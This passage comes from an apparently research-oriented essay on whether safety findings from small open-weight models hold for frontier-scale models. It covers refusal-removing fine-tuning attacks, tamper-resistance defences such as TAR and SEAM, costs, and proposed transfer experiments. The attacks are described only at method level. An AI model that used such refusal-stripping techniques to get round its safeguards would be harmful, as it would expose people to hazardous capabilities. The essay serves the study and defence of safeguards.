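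Researchers have since tested some of these extrapolations. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists separate studies in which fine-tuning removed refusals from models of 13 and 70 billion parameters and from a closed model. The objection is therefore weak against the finding that fine-tuning removes refusals, but strong against findings that nobody has repeated on a larger model, especially findings that a defence worked.

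Critics such as Murphy and colleagues also point to what small open models lack, above all hazardous capabilities and a company's outer defences. Researchers can partly make up for the missing capabilities by testing on stand-in subjects such as medicine. They can account for the missing defences by presenting a result as a finding about the model's weights rather than the service.

Another objection is that researchers develop and test their methods on a few checkpoints, which are saved versions of models. In February 2026, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* counted only two published defences that gave some resistance to harmful fine-tuning and had public models, RepNoise and TAR. When many studies test the same models, researchers can easily mistake an oddity of one checkpoint for a property of the method.

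Hossain and colleagues addressed this by applying seven defences to three models each. But they used the settings from the original papers, so a defence's inventor could reply that it failed because those settings were wrong for the new model. Booster's results give this reply some support, since it did much better on one model after they tuned it, though only against a mild attack. A failure on a new checkpoint is better evidence against a defence if someone has made a serious effort to tune it first.

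### Small models and open models have different uses

Experiments on small models take less compute, whether or not the models are open. A closed developer can train small models with the same recipe as its frontier system, which should isolate the effect of size better than tests on another company's small model. But outsiders can't inspect closed models, so they can't check the results unless the developer publishes enough about how it got them.

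A good case for publishing small models may not justify publishing the largest ones. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. Sceptics reply that safety researchers mostly used small models distilled from R1 and seldom used the full weights. If the sceptics are right, most of the research benefit came from models that posed much less risk.

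Weights aren't always what outsiders need most. A study of data filtering needs training data, code and a way to measure the result, and its authors train the models themselves. Casper and colleagues stress that developers should also be open about their methods and evaluations. They checked the documentation for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025. None of it mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only gpt-oss came with tests of what happens after tampering. (A developer may of course have used a method without mentioning it.)

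Using both open and closed models may be better than relying on either alone. In the blog post's data, 64.2% of the studies whose models were known used both, and 25.8% used only open models. Among the most-cited studies, the shares were 72.0% and 12.9%. Well-funded teams can probably afford more models and also attract more citations, so using both may not be what made these studies influential. Still, a result that holds on both kinds of model has passed at least one test of transfer.

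### The largest open models as test models

Outside researchers can now work on open models of roughly frontier size. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) in July 2026, and Mistral released those of Mistral Large 4 (1 trillion) in late October. According to Kimi, K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* puts the gap between open and closed models at perhaps three to five months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that the gap in cybersecurity has been shrinking this year.

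Both models are mixtures of experts. Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters per token, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026), and K3 uses about 104 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. The table uses the earlier rule of thumb for full fine-tuning and the same price of $19,000 per A100.

| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Full fine-tuning | A100s needed | Hardware price |
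|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical small open model, 8 billion | 16 GB | 64 GB | 1 | $19,000 |
| Mistral Large 4, 1 trillion | 2 TB | 8 TB | 100 | $1.9 million |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 22.4 TB | 280 | $5.3 million |

Just running K3 is expensive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, which would cost about 17 million yuan (over $2 million), according to the Chinese commentator 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*. These are minimum figures, which leave out networking, storage and electricity.

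The main obstacle is memory. Large 4 needs 125 times as much as a dense model with 8 billion parameters, but only about six times as much arithmetic per token. Using a fine-tuning service that shares its hardware among many customers, as Tinker does for other models, could therefore cost much less than buying the hardware. Testing prompts costs even less. Moonshot's service charges $15 per million output tokens, so 313 StrongREJECT requests would cost about $47 even if each answer ran to 10,000 tokens.

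Safeguard researchers use models this large mostly to test what the models' developers have already built. Hadetskyi and colleagues tried to remove refusals from Kimi K2, which has about 1 trillion parameters, and the British and American testing bodies measured K3's ability to attack networks. Researchers seldom test new defences at this scale. The unlearning method PINT was tested on models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the published tests of TAR and SEAM used models with at most 8 billion.

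Weights of this size are little help for studying pretraining methods. According to Franzen, Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 GPUs for roughly two months. A fair test of a data filter would need a second run of about the same length.

One very large model is also a poor substitute for frontier systems in general. Mistral measured how often several open models refused malicious cybersecurity requests. Its own Large 4 refused 97% of them, Kimi K3 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters 84%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. The exact ranking deserves some suspicion because Mistral's model came first in Mistral's own comparison. But a spread of 46 percentage points suggests that the training recipe still matters a great deal, and testing only one of these models could give a very misleading picture of the others.

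### How far one result should move a developer

A hypothetical developer is considering a defence that researchers have tested only on a model with 8 billion parameters. Before seeing the test result, it thinks there is a 20% chance that the defence would withstand attacks on its frontier model. The small-model test could be light, with the inventors using their own attacks, or hard, with an outside team searching for an attack that works. The 20% prior and the table's first two rows are assumed, and the other two rows follow from them.

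| | Light test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the defence would hold on the frontier model (assumed) | 95% | 70% |
| Chance of passing if it would not (assumed) | 60% | 10% |
| Developer's belief after a success | 28% | 64% |
| Developer's belief after a failure | 3% | 8% |

For a success in the hard test, Bayes' rule gives

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 64%

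If a defence passes the light test, the developer should be only slightly more confident in it, because most bad defences would pass too. Failing that test is nearly conclusive evidence against the defence. In the hard test, a pass multiplies the odds in the defence's favour by seven, while a failure divides them by only three. So whether failures are more informative than successes depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence, as well as on the difference in size between the models.

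The 70% pass rate for good defences allows for some failing on a small model because it has too little capacity for them. If only 40% passed, a failure would leave the developer's belief at 14% instead of 8%. Someone who thinks tamper resistance gets easier with scale should therefore give less weight to failures at 8 billion parameters.

A 64% chance that a defence will hold up is far too low to justify publishing the weights of a dangerous model. But the hard test could still save a lot of money. Out of 100 such defences, 20 would hold up on the frontier model. Of those 20, 14 would pass the hard test, along with 8 of the other 80. The developer would then need 22 expensive tests instead of 100, but would miss six good defences.

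A second success would multiply the odds by seven again, raising the developer's belief to 92%, only if it were independent of the first. If both models came from the same family and faced the same attacks, anything that made the first test misleading would probably affect the second too. A success at 70 billion parameters would be much stronger evidence than another at 8 billion.

### Experiments that would test transfer

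Researchers could replace the assumed numbers with measured ones by testing the same defences on small and large models and publishing every outcome. A good study would include at least three sizes trained alike, each with and without the defence, for six models in all. The third size is needed to show whether the trend bends, since a straight line fits any two points. Rathi and Radford were able to test six sizes because they trained the models themselves. Among existing models, the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 are probably best for testing defences that start from finished weights, since the versions below 8 billion are distilled.

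The researchers should also decide in advance how they will measure the effect of model size. Otherwise they could choose whichever measure suits them, as the relearning results for filtered models showed. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), an early report from Howe and colleagues' project, is a good example of studying one question at several model sizes. The later paper added a second model family, which makes the broad pattern more believable than a trend in Pythia alone.

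The next step is to publish a prediction before testing the largest model, and Kuo and colleagues' results are enough to make one. SEAM cut attack success by 30 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and by 12 at 8 billion. At 70 billion, it should make attacks about 7 points more successful if its benefit falls linearly with the logarithm of model size, but still cut success by about 5 points if the benefit follows a power law. TAR's benefit showed no consistent trend with size, so the simplest prediction is its average, about 49 points.

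With 313 requests per model, sampling error would be about 6 percentage points either way, just small enough to tell the two predictions for SEAM apart. The testers would have to give every model the same number of attack attempts, which Kuo and colleagues did not do. Even a wrong prediction would be useful, because it would show that the small models were a poor guide.

AI companies already know how to use small models to predict the capabilities of larger ones. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of its performance on a coding test, based on models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. Registered predictions about safeguards seem to be much rarer.

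Finally, a developer should repeat the experiment on a closed model. Outsiders can rarely do this, as Bowen and colleagues found with GPT-4o. The developer could report the defence's effect on two of its models and how many times more compute it used to train the larger one, without disclosing the size of either.

The nearest published examples go in the other direction. Wu and colleagues, for example, used open models to test what OpenAI had found about thinking time on its own models. Casper and colleagues warn that companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models, and that some developers' terms obstruct good-faith safety testing. But Mistral planned about three weeks of testing by developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before releasing Large 4's weights. A developer could use a period like that to run outside researchers' experiments and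 compare the results with predictions those researchers had already published.
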